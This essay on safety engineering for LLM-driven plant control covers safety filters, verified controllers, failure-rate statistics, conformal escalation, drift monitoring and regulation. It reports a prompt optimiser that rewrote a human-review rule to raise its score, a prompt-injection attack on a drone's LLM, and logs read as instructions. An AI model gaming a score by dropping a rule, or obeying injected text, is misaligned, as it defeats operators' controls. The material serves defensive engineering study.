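A fixed cap of 80 on every target would also protect this reactor, but the filter lets it heat faster. When the reactor is at 50 degrees, the filter allows a target of 110, and the reactor can reach 78 degrees in 13 minutes instead of 26. A drone's safe speed depends on its distance to the nearest obstacle, so a fixed speed cap would have to be very low to be safe everywhere.

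### What the proof takes for granted

The filter needs a valid plant model. If the model can be wrong by half a degree per minute, the filter must allow for the largest error and require 70.2 + 0.1u + 0.5 ≤ 78.4, which lowers the highest permitted target from 82 to 77. If the filter ignores the error, the reactor passes 80 degrees in the third minute when the LLM keeps proposing 95 and the error is always in the warmer direction. Allowing for the error sacrifices some performance. If the model turns out to be exact, the reactor settles at 77.5 degrees under the same proposals, 2.5 degrees below the limit.

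An engineer also needs evidence for the half-degree figure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid. A model that predicts the reactor well near 60 degrees may be wrong near 80, where the reaction runs faster.

Reliable sensors are equally important. If the thermometer reads one degree low and the LLM keeps requesting 95, the filter allows the true temperature to rise towards 80.5. An outdated reading can have the same effect, so the filter needs limits on both the age and the error of its measurements.

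The plant must also have enough actuator authority, meaning equipment strong enough to carry out the correction. Suppose an unexpected side reaction adds 4 degrees a minute and the lowest target available is 50. Even then, the reactor goes from 78 to 79.2 degrees, then to 80.3. No command satisfies the inequality, so 80 − x is not a control barrier function for this plant, and a more conservative α would not help. The engineer would need stronger cooling or a way to stop the reaction, and would have to discover this before the filter went into service.

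Finally, a safe action must always be available, even when the filter's calculation fails. Keeping the last command is often a poor choice. The filtered target of 82 is safe for the minute the filter calculated it for, but if it stays in force, the reactor passes 80 degrees in the seventh minute, so a timeout should switch the target to a value such as 60. The battery robot's filter can stop the arm's commanded movement when it finds no acceptable correction.

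### Safe without being useful

A filter does not make the LLM's decisions good. If the right temperature is 60 degrees and the LLM always outputs 95, the filter holds the reactor just under 80 and the product may be ruined.

A filter also does not guarantee progress. If an LLM keeps commanding a drone to fly through a wall, a correct filter may leave the drone hovering at the wall until its battery runs low. Hovering is then no longer safe, so the filter needs a landing procedure.

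Filtering also removes information from the scores that a prompt search uses. With the reactor at 78 degrees, the filter changes proposals of 85, 95 and 150 to 82, and all three receive the same score, so the selector cannot distinguish a prompt whose proposals are slightly too high from one whose proposals are wildly wrong. An engineer can reduce this problem by recording the original proposals, counting how often the filter changes them, and penalising prompts that rely on it.

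### Backup controllers and fixed menus

Looking one step ahead is not enough when a correction takes time to work. Suppose the reactor's emergency cooling needs three minutes to take effect, and the temperature can rise by up to one degree a minute in that time. A reactor at 78 degrees is still below the limit, but it may exceed the limit even if the cooling is switched on immediately.

A predictive safety filter handles this with a backup controller, a conventional controller that engineers have shown can bring the plant to a safe condition. Before accepting a proposal, the filter simulates the command followed by the backup. In this example, it accepts a target only if the reactor will be at 77 degrees or below when the minute ends. If the next proposal fails the test or the LLM times out, the backup takes over from a state in which it is known to work.

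Some safety rules concern order and timing, for example that the reactor must cool below 50 degrees within an hour of an alarm. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that a filter can enforce such rules whatever commands the main controller proposes. For each command, the filter calculates whether the plant could still satisfy the rule afterwards, and it intervenes only if the plant could not. The guarantee again holds only if the rule can be satisfied from the starting state.

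The backup should not depend on the component it guards against. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls a barrier policy-independent if it can act without relying on the learned controller. Its examples include mechanical limits, interlocks, safety-rated stops and separately evaluated filters. The eleven safety functions in the simulated acetone plant, which the LLM agents could not override, are of this type.

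Another option is to give the LLM a short menu of actions that engineers have verified. A reactor menu might contain "hold 55", "hold 60", "hold 65" and "shut down". With four entries, an engineer can analyse each one from every permitted starting temperature, which is impossible for free text. The engineer must also check what happens when the LLM switches between entries.

### How the designs performed

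*SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a control barrier function to a simulated drone that chases another drone among obstacles. The LLM gives a rough direction, which the program turns into a cone of possible directions. The cone might extend 10 degrees from the centre line for precise tracking and 60 for an emergency manoeuvre. For every direction in the cone, the program predicts the drone's position and its distance to the nearest obstacle. It then subtracts a safety margin from the smallest distance. If the result is acceptable, a controller trained by reinforcement learning continues the chase. If not, a second LLM-driven controller steers the drone away.

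In the main test, with five obstacles, the drone caught its target in 90% of flights. It was free of danger in 99.73% of time steps, but only 92% of flights had no dangerous step. The per-flight figure matters more for safety, since one collision can end a flight. The best competing method on this measure had 80% danger-free flights and caught the target in 64% of flights.

The filter also helped in a further test with the obstacles moved to random positions, where 85% of flights were free of danger with it and 45% without it. The full system also retrieved advice from a store of written knowledge about drone tactics. Without that store, adding the filter raised the danger-free share from 60% to 90%, but the drone caught its target in only 55% of flights, compared with 80% for the full system. The percentages for whole flights in this test are all multiples of five, so there may have been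 as few as 20 flights per version, and small differences mean little.

The share of flights free of danger ranged from 65% to 85% across six LLMs, and was lowest with the smallest. These results conflict with Zhao and colleagues' description of the certification as "provable", because if the filter's guarantee held, every flight would be free of danger whichever LLM made the proposals.

Some likely reasons lie in the design. The proof assumes a known plant model and, for each of a set of basic directions, a safety function and a feasible command that satisfy the barrier inequality. It then averages these functions to cover the directions in between. A positive average can hide a negative margin, as when margins of 3 metres and −1 metre average to 1 metre. The check in the flight program instead uses the smallest predicted distance. When that check fails, the drone depends on an LLM to avoid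 the obstacle, so the fallback is not independent. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that filtering reduces danger in simulation, but they have not shown that their drone stays in the safe set.

*From Prompts to Protection* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "unified safety-verifier" for drones used by emergency services. In path planning, the LLM can choose only from a few directions, such as north, south, east and west, and fixed rules remove unsafe choices. The paper gives no proof that these rules keep the drone safe and reports no test of the verifier.

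Emami and colleagues' experiment concerns a different risk, in which an attacker inserts a misleading example into the prompt of an LLM that decides which ground sensor the drone should serve. The attack substantially increased the cost, which is based on lost data. This is evidence that an attacker can manipulate the LLM through its prompt, but it does not show that the verifier would stop a dangerous manoeuvre. Emami and colleagues do not claim convergence, and rely on measured feedback and the restricted set of actions. This is reasonable, but the safety of the approach depends on rules they have not evaluated.

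In a master's thesis in aerospace engineering from summer 2026, an LLM made each decision by choosing one manoeuvre and its parameters from a small library of verified flight primitives. A model predictive controller, which plans by simulating the drone's motion over a short period ahead, then carried out the horizontal movement and steered around obstacles. Tests in a flight simulator used several LLMs, from GPT-5.2 to a small model running locally. When the predictive controller was switched off, the drone hit an obstacle that the LLM had correctly reported.

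This shows that recognising a hazard is not enough if nothing turns the warning into a safe path. It does not establish that the whole system is safe, because the LLM supplied the obstacle information and the predictive controller could not be relied on to avoid an obstacle the LLM had missed. The avoidance constraint was also "soft", meaning that the controller could violate it but incurred a penalty for doing so. A hard constraint based on independent sensors would give stronger protection.

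The same separation is possible in a laboratory. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) lets an LLM write programs for an experiment that traps charged atoms. Every call to the hardware goes first to a filter, which forwards only the calls it approves. The filter guards against reasoning errors and misleading text in logs. The paper tests the limits of this protection and does not claim that the filter can resist a determined attacker.

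### When the limit is only a sentence

Writing a limit into the prompt is easier than building a filter, but a prompt search may edit the limit. Acharya and colleagues tested this with SPLICE, their search method that can freeze parts of a prompt. The task was to label the sentiment of short texts. The prompt contained seven clauses that the search was supposed to preserve, covering the output format, the use of a tool, safety and one business rule. Under the business rule, the LLM had to send any text that mentioned "film" or "movie" for human review instead of classifying it.

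The score counted only correct sentiment labels, so the LLM got zero whenever it obeyed the business rule. The rule applied to 26% of the examples. Acharya and colleagues ran the same optimiser with four levels of protection:

| Protection for the clauses | Candidates with the rule changed | Score seen by the optimiser | Score that credits the rule | Compliance with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
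| Frozen | 0% | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable, in separate blocks | 98.2% | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0% |
| Editable, as one block of text | 88.2% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Editable, with an instruction not to edit | 72.8% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

The editable versions gained about 10 points on the score available to the optimiser but lost about 17 on the score that mattered. With the instruction not to edit, every candidate kept at least part of the rule, but most reworded it and compliance almost disappeared.

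None of the searches changed the safety clauses, which could be obeyed without lowering the score. The experiment therefore shows that optimisers give up a rule when breaking it raises the score, not that they target safety text in general. Plant limits are often rules of this kind. If the score rewards output and a hotter reactor produces more, the LLM scores lower every time it obeys the sentence "Keep the target below 65 degrees".

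The result for the frozen clause is more troubling. Before optimisation, the LLM followed the rule in 96.5% of the cases where it applied. Afterwards, it followed the rule in 66.8%. The clause was identical and only the surrounding text had changed, so the most natural explanation is that the new text partly overrode the rule. Acharya and colleagues did not identify which edits were responsible. They used one task, one model (Gemma 3 27B) and three runs, so the drop may be much larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, an engineer who froze a safety instruction and checked only its wording would have missed the drop in compliance.

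### Separating control fields from text

An optimiser can also revise a prompt so that the LLM's answers are no longer in a format the software can use. For example, if the reactor program needs a number and the LLM answers "probably about 60", the program cannot use the answer, even if the advice is sensible.

*Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) divides each LLM's answer into two parts. The control part has fixed fields with permitted values, and only this part determines what the program does next. The data part is ordinary text, which other LLMs can read. The optimiser can revise the instructions about the task, but not the definitions of the control fields or the program that checks them.

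They prove that no invalid control value can reach the program's decisions, whatever prompt the optimiser writes. The proof has three conditions:

1. The program's decisions about what to do next use only the checked control fields and always lead to a valid next step.
2. The optimiser cannot change the instructions that define those fields.
3. If an answer is invalid, the software asks again a limited number of times, then uses a valid default or reports a controlled failure.

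The frozen instructions could lose some of their effect, as the frozen business rule did. But here a program also checks the answer, so the guarantee does not depend on the LLM following the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on reasoning puzzles, reviews of scientific papers and two insurance tasks. Every run with the separation eventually produced valid control values. When TextGrad could edit everything, none of the runs on the reviews did, and only 56.7% of those on the harder insurance task did. The separated system was also more accurate on that insurance task (36.7% against 18.3%), though another experiment suggests that such gains came mainly from giving the optimiser feedback on individual examples.

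Zhang and colleagues state that valid control values can still be wrong, and an accuracy of 36.7% with perfectly valid outputs illustrates this limit of the guarantee. A reactor field that accepts any number from 50 to 110 would accept 95 when the reactor is at 78 degrees. The field check ensures that the safety filter receives a number, which the filter then has to cut to 82. The default value has to pass through the filter as well, because a poor default produces a wrong rating in an insurance program but becomes a command in a plant.

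## Testing a fixed prompt and arguing that it is safe enough

An engineer can avoid most of the convergence problem by running the search offline, on a simulator or stored cases. When the search ends, the engineer freezes everything that affects the LLM's answers: the prompt, the weights, the sampling settings, the serving software and the program that checks the output. This fixed configuration is then tested and goes into service only if it passes. A search that fails to converge can at worst produce a poor candidate, which the tests should reject.

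These tests need fresh cases. The prompt that scores best in a search does so partly by luck, so the cases used to select it cannot also be used to certify it.

### Controllers that a program can check

The strongest version of this approach uses the LLM only at design time and puts only the verified controller it wrote into service. An early example from 2024, LLM4PLC, wrote code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, valves and heaters. According to *SemaPLC* (2026), it revised its programs using feedback from a compiler, a user and a model checker, which explores the states a program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property.

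More recent work adds machine-checked proofs. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have an LLM propose a controller together with a certificate, which is a Lyapunov function or a barrier function. In one of their examples, the plant's state is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The process went like this:

1. The LLM proposed the commands −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²), with the barrier W = 1 − x₁² − x₂². W is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it.
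2. The program turned the safety claim into four conditions. The commands must stay between −1 and 1, the circle must contain every starting state, the unsafe region must lie outside the circle, and W must be rising wherever the state touches the circle.
3. Automatic solvers searched for counterexamples and proved that the first three conditions have none.
4. The fourth condition contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver had not finished after 30 seconds.
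5. An LLM wrote a proof of the fourth condition in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejected two attempts and accepted the third, which shows that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

The state therefore turns back whenever it reaches the circle and never gets to the unsafe region. This holds for every permitted starting state and for all time, which no number of simulated runs could establish. Nobody has to trust the LLM's reasoning, because Lean's kernel rechecks the finished proof against the formal definitions. The kernel is a small program, as *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) explains.

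Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 test systems this way, compared with 63 when the LLM made a single proposal without feedback. Between them, five earlier tools could attempt 51 of the systems. They produced certificates for 19, of which 11 passed a strict check. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51. Failure to find a certificate does not mean that a system is unsafe.

A formal proof shows only that a program satisfies the stated properties, and those properties can be wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, ran LLM-written PLC programs in simulated plants, where a gripper can be slow and a workpiece can be left behind. One program, written with Agents4PLC, passed its formal checks but could never finish its task. It waited for confirmation that the next machine had received the workpiece before releasing it, but the workpiece could only arrive after the release. Agents4PLC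 had also generated the properties used in the checks, and they contained the same misreading of the sensor. An engineer should therefore write the safety properties independently of whatever writes the program.

The results across all the cases also give little reason to rely on automatic checking. GPT-5.5 working alone completed 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones. Four systems that added checks and revisions to the same model did not consistently do better. Newer models may do better, and Kim and colleagues had to adapt the four systems to their benchmark.

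### Three million hours without a failure

Some supervisors are useful because they read logs and procedures, which no short formula can do. For these supervisors, the engineer has to estimate a failure rate from trials.

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean record would be surprising, and the engineer can reject that value with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

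(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 decisions without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of decisions. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Dangerous failures in a plant have to be much rarer. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, limits their rate by safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 2, the second of four levels, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, according to *Software SILs*. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that showing a system meets this limit with 95% confidence takes 3 million failure-free hours. That is about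 342 years on one reactor, or nearly three and a half years on a hundred identical ones. A single failure during testing raises the total to about 4.7 million hours.

*Software SILs* gives another bound, for software whose faults engineers fix as soon as they appear. A fault that causes r failures an hour survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−rT), so afterwards it adds r · e^(−rT) to the expected failure rate. The most it can add is 1/(eT), when r = 1/T. After 10,000 hours of testing, each original fault can therefore still add as many as 37 failures per million hours. To meet the SIL 2 limit, the software must have started with at most 0.027 dangerous faults on average, which means roughly a 97% chance of having had none. Most of that confidence has to come from analysing the design, and an LLM's weights are very hard to analyse.

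### What has to be true of the trials

Ladkin and Littlewood warn against simply putting operating hours into the formula, because the mix of inputs in future use must be exactly the same as the mix in the trials. For example, some software has a maintenance mode that one particular input switches on. Its operating history may not contain that input, because nobody uses the mode in normal service. If a new installation occasionally sends the input, the software will occasionally fail, despite its perfect record. For an LLM supervisor, the equivalent might be an unusual log entry that the model reads as an instruction.

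Their other conditions are also demanding:

- The software must behave the same way whatever happened in earlier trials.
- The chance of failure must stay constant.
- Somebody must detect every failure, including one that another fault hides.
- Nothing unrecorded in the surroundings may affect the result. In one assessment, the developer was sure that the software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

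A reactor with memory violates the first condition if each minute counts as a trial. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by treating everything between one reset and the next as a single trial. For the reactor, a trial could be a day-long batch from a cold start to shutdown. An engineer would then need 3,000 failure-free batches, or about eight years, to show that fewer than one batch in 1,000 fails.

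They also require deterministic software. The arithmetic can still hold with random sampling, as it does for coin tosses, but only if the probabilities stay the same from trial to trial. That is hard to show for an LLM on a shared server.

### Shortening the test

A simulator can run faster than the physical plant. At one decision a minute, 3 million hours of operation contain 180 million decisions. If the LLM takes a second over each, one copy would need 5.7 years, and a hundred copies running in parallel would need about three weeks. The simulated hours count as evidence only if the simulated plant fails in the same ways as the real one. Kim and colleagues, for example, have not compared their simulated machines with measurements from physical equipment.

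Rare-event sampling concentrates the trials where failures are likely. Suppose a sensor fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and the supervisor is dangerous only during such faults. A limit of one failure per million hours then allows one failure per 1,000 faults. Showing that the supervisor meets this limit takes 3,000 simulated faults instead of 3 million hours. A related method, splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. If one run in 100 reaches 70 degrees, one in 100 of those reaches 75, and one in 100 of those reaches 80, the chance of reaching 80 is one in a million. The engineer can estimate each stage's probability from a few thousand runs by restarting the simulator from the hot states it has already reached.

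Neither method covers a danger that the simulator leaves out. If the real reactor can also overheat because of a contaminated feed, tests on 3,000 sensor faults provide no evidence about that danger.

A safety filter can shorten testing further. Suppose the LLM makes a dangerous proposal at most once in 1,000 hours, and the filter misses at most one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through at most once in a million hours. The engineer can support the first figure with 3,000 hours (125 days) of testing without a dangerous proposal, and the second by showing that the filter blocks all of 3,000 dangerous test proposals. Each test gives 95% confidence in its figure, so the engineer can be at least 90% confident in both. The calculation fails if a single fault can cause both failures, such as a fault in a thermometer that the LLM and the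 filter both rely on.

If an engineer changes one word of the prompt after 2,900 clean hours, the LLM's part of this evidence has to be collected again, because those hours came from a configuration that is no longer in service. Most one-word edits are probably harmless, but changing "below" to "above" is not. The tests of the filter remain valid because they never depended on the prompt. An engineer who expects to revise the prompt often should therefore base as much of the safety argument as possible on the filter.

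### When the LLM should ask for help

An LLM can also pass difficult decisions to a person. Du and Chan suggest conformal prediction for this, a method that turns an LLM's confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. *CoFineLLM* (2025) sets out the procedure for robot planners. Applied to the reactor, with a menu of four actions, it might go like this:

1. The engineer collects 19 past situations and decides the correct action at every step of each.
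2. The LLM rates its confidence in each action on the menu. The score for a situation is 1 minus its confidence in the correct action, taken at the step where that confidence was lowest.
3. The engineer sorts the 19 scores from low to high and takes the 18th, here 0.70.
4. In a new situation, the program keeps every action in which the LLM's confidence is above 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
5. If one action is left, the supervisor carries it out. Otherwise it asks the operator.

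Suppose the LLM assigns a confidence of 0.55 to "hold 60", 0.35 to "hold 55", 0.08 to "hold 65" and 0.02 to "shut down". Two actions pass the threshold, so the operator decides. If the LLM's confidence in "hold 60" were 0.90, the supervisor would act without asking the operator.

If the new situation is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, so the correct action is in the set at every step with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the LLM's confidence is badly calibrated, which only leads to larger sets and more frequent questions.

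By the same counting, lowering the permitted risk from 10% to one in a million per situation would require at least 999,999 past situations. The 90% guarantee is also an average over all situations. If sensor faults make up 5% of them, the correct action could be missing in every fault without violating the guarantee.

Situations are "of the same kind" if they are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to raise alarms for a two-armed robot, warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour break this assumption in service. Because the system's thresholds come only from normal runs, its guarantee covers false alarms but does not limit the number of missed failures.

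Each decision in the reactor affects the situations that follow, which also breaks exchangeability. Treating a whole batch as one situation helps, as it did with the rule of three. Prompt optimisation is a bigger problem if the search has used the 19 calibration situations to improve the prompt, because the LLM will then look more confident and accurate on them than on new ones, and the threshold will be too strict. The engineer has to freeze the prompt before collecting new situations for calibration.

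### Watching for change

Even a frozen system needs monitoring, because plants wear and a provider may alter a model. An ordinary statistical test has, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm, but only if the data are checked once. An engineer who repeats the test every hour will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried the usual rolling test on two sets of LLM evaluation data in which nothing had changed, and the test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in one set and 67% in the other.

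Sequential tests keep their error rate however often somebody looks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains them as betting against the claim that all is well. Suppose the claim is that the safety filter has to correct at most 1% of the LLM's proposals. A program starts with one imaginary dollar. After each correction it multiplies its money by 3, and after each uncorrected proposal by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

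0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

so the program cannot expect to gain. The chance that its money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, even if the bet runs for years. If the rate of corrections rises to 3%, the money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 230 decisions, which takes just under four hours.

This bet requires the chance of a correction to be at most 1% at every decision, whatever happened just before. In the reactor, corrections come in runs. When the temperature is 78 degrees and the LLM keeps proposing 95, the filter corrects it every minute, and three corrections at the start of the bet bring the money to 27 dollars. Counting each run as one event would be better. The general theory does not need a Markov assumption, so an engineer can also bet against a model that includes the plant's memory, if one is available.

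The same difficulty occurs in real data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied one family of sequential detectors to streams of forecasts, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The harm came from the automatic response to a different alarm of this type. None of the methods the paper reviews includes a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong.

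A rollback trigger, which returns the plant to an earlier configuration after an alarm, should therefore lead to a well-understood configuration that sacrifices little production. Restoring last month's prompt may not be enough, because its combination with this month's model is untested. The reactor could instead hold a fixed target of 60 under its inner controller until an engineer has investigated. A false alarm would then mean a few hours of less well-tuned production. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also recommends separating harmful changes from harmless ones, so that only the harmful ones lead to costly action.

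Failures that happen once in a million hours are too rare to monitor directly, so a monitor has to count more frequent warning signs, such as corrections by the filter. The engineer then has to argue that these signs increase before the danger does.

### Standards and law

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety system, followed by a return to whichever stage of the work the change affects. Voting on the third edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. According to the IEC, the new scope clarifies that AI is a class of software technology, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. The new edition also revises the annex on software "proven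 in use", which Ladkin and Littlewood had called sparse and sometimes misleading.

Some of that guidance exists already. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The filtered reactor is an example of guarded equipment, and LLM2Cert is a design tool. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is still in development and will set them. The comment period for the draft of its third part, on examples, closed in April 2026.

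The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

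It is unclear whether an LLM with fixed weights and a changing prompt can be said to "continue to learn", or whether a one-word edit affects compliance. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). There is still time to settle the matter because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's summary. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. An operator who keeps optimising a prompt could therefore lose the exemption without intending to redesign the system.

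US medical-device law has the most developed procedure for planned change. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under its final guidance for AI devices, first issued in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

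A reactor operator could borrow the idea. The plan might allow new wording in the part of the prompt that explains sensor readings if the new version passes tests on 3,000 simulated faults and the filter stays the same. Replacing the model would fall outside the plan and require a full review.

### A safety case for the reactor

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. Suppose the reactor's vessel is in danger only above 90 degrees. The safety filter is designed to keep the temperature below 80, and a separate shutdown system cuts the heat if that limit is exceeded. The main claim is that the reactor exceeds 90 degrees less than once in a million hours.

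| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor passes 80 degrees less than once in 1,000 hours | The filter's proof holds while its plant model and sensors are accurate enough | A machine-checked proof, plant tests of the model's error, and 3,000 hours of operation without passing 80 | A new prompt, model, catalyst or sensor |
| The shutdown fails less than once in 1,000 demands | It is simple and resets after every use, so each demand is a separate trial | 3,000 successful test demands | New shutdown equipment or software |
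| The filter and the shutdown do not fail together | They have separate thermometers, power supplies and ways of removing heat | A design review and deliberate faults in each part | Rewiring or a shared replacement part |
| The plant runs the configuration that passed the tests | The weights and prompt are stored locally, and a program compares them with the approved copies | Logs of each comparison and a sequential test on the filter's corrections | An alarm or a failed comparison |

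The first row includes the prompt because a worse prompt can increase the number of demands on the shutdown, even though the filter's proof holds for any proposal. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the error does no harm when the LLM usually proposes 60, but the true temperature goes past 80 when the LLM keeps proposing 95.

The 3,000 hours in the first row are the weakest evidence in the table. They cover only 125 days, which may include no summer heatwave, no change of catalyst and no new operator, and the rule of three applies only if the future resembles the test. The engineer could add simulated faults for each of these conditions, or limit the approval to the conditions that the test covered. Ladkin and Littlewood would also require documents showing that every failure was detected. Here that requires a second, independent thermometer, because a thermometer that gives the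 filter a false reading would also fail to record that the reactor had passed 80.
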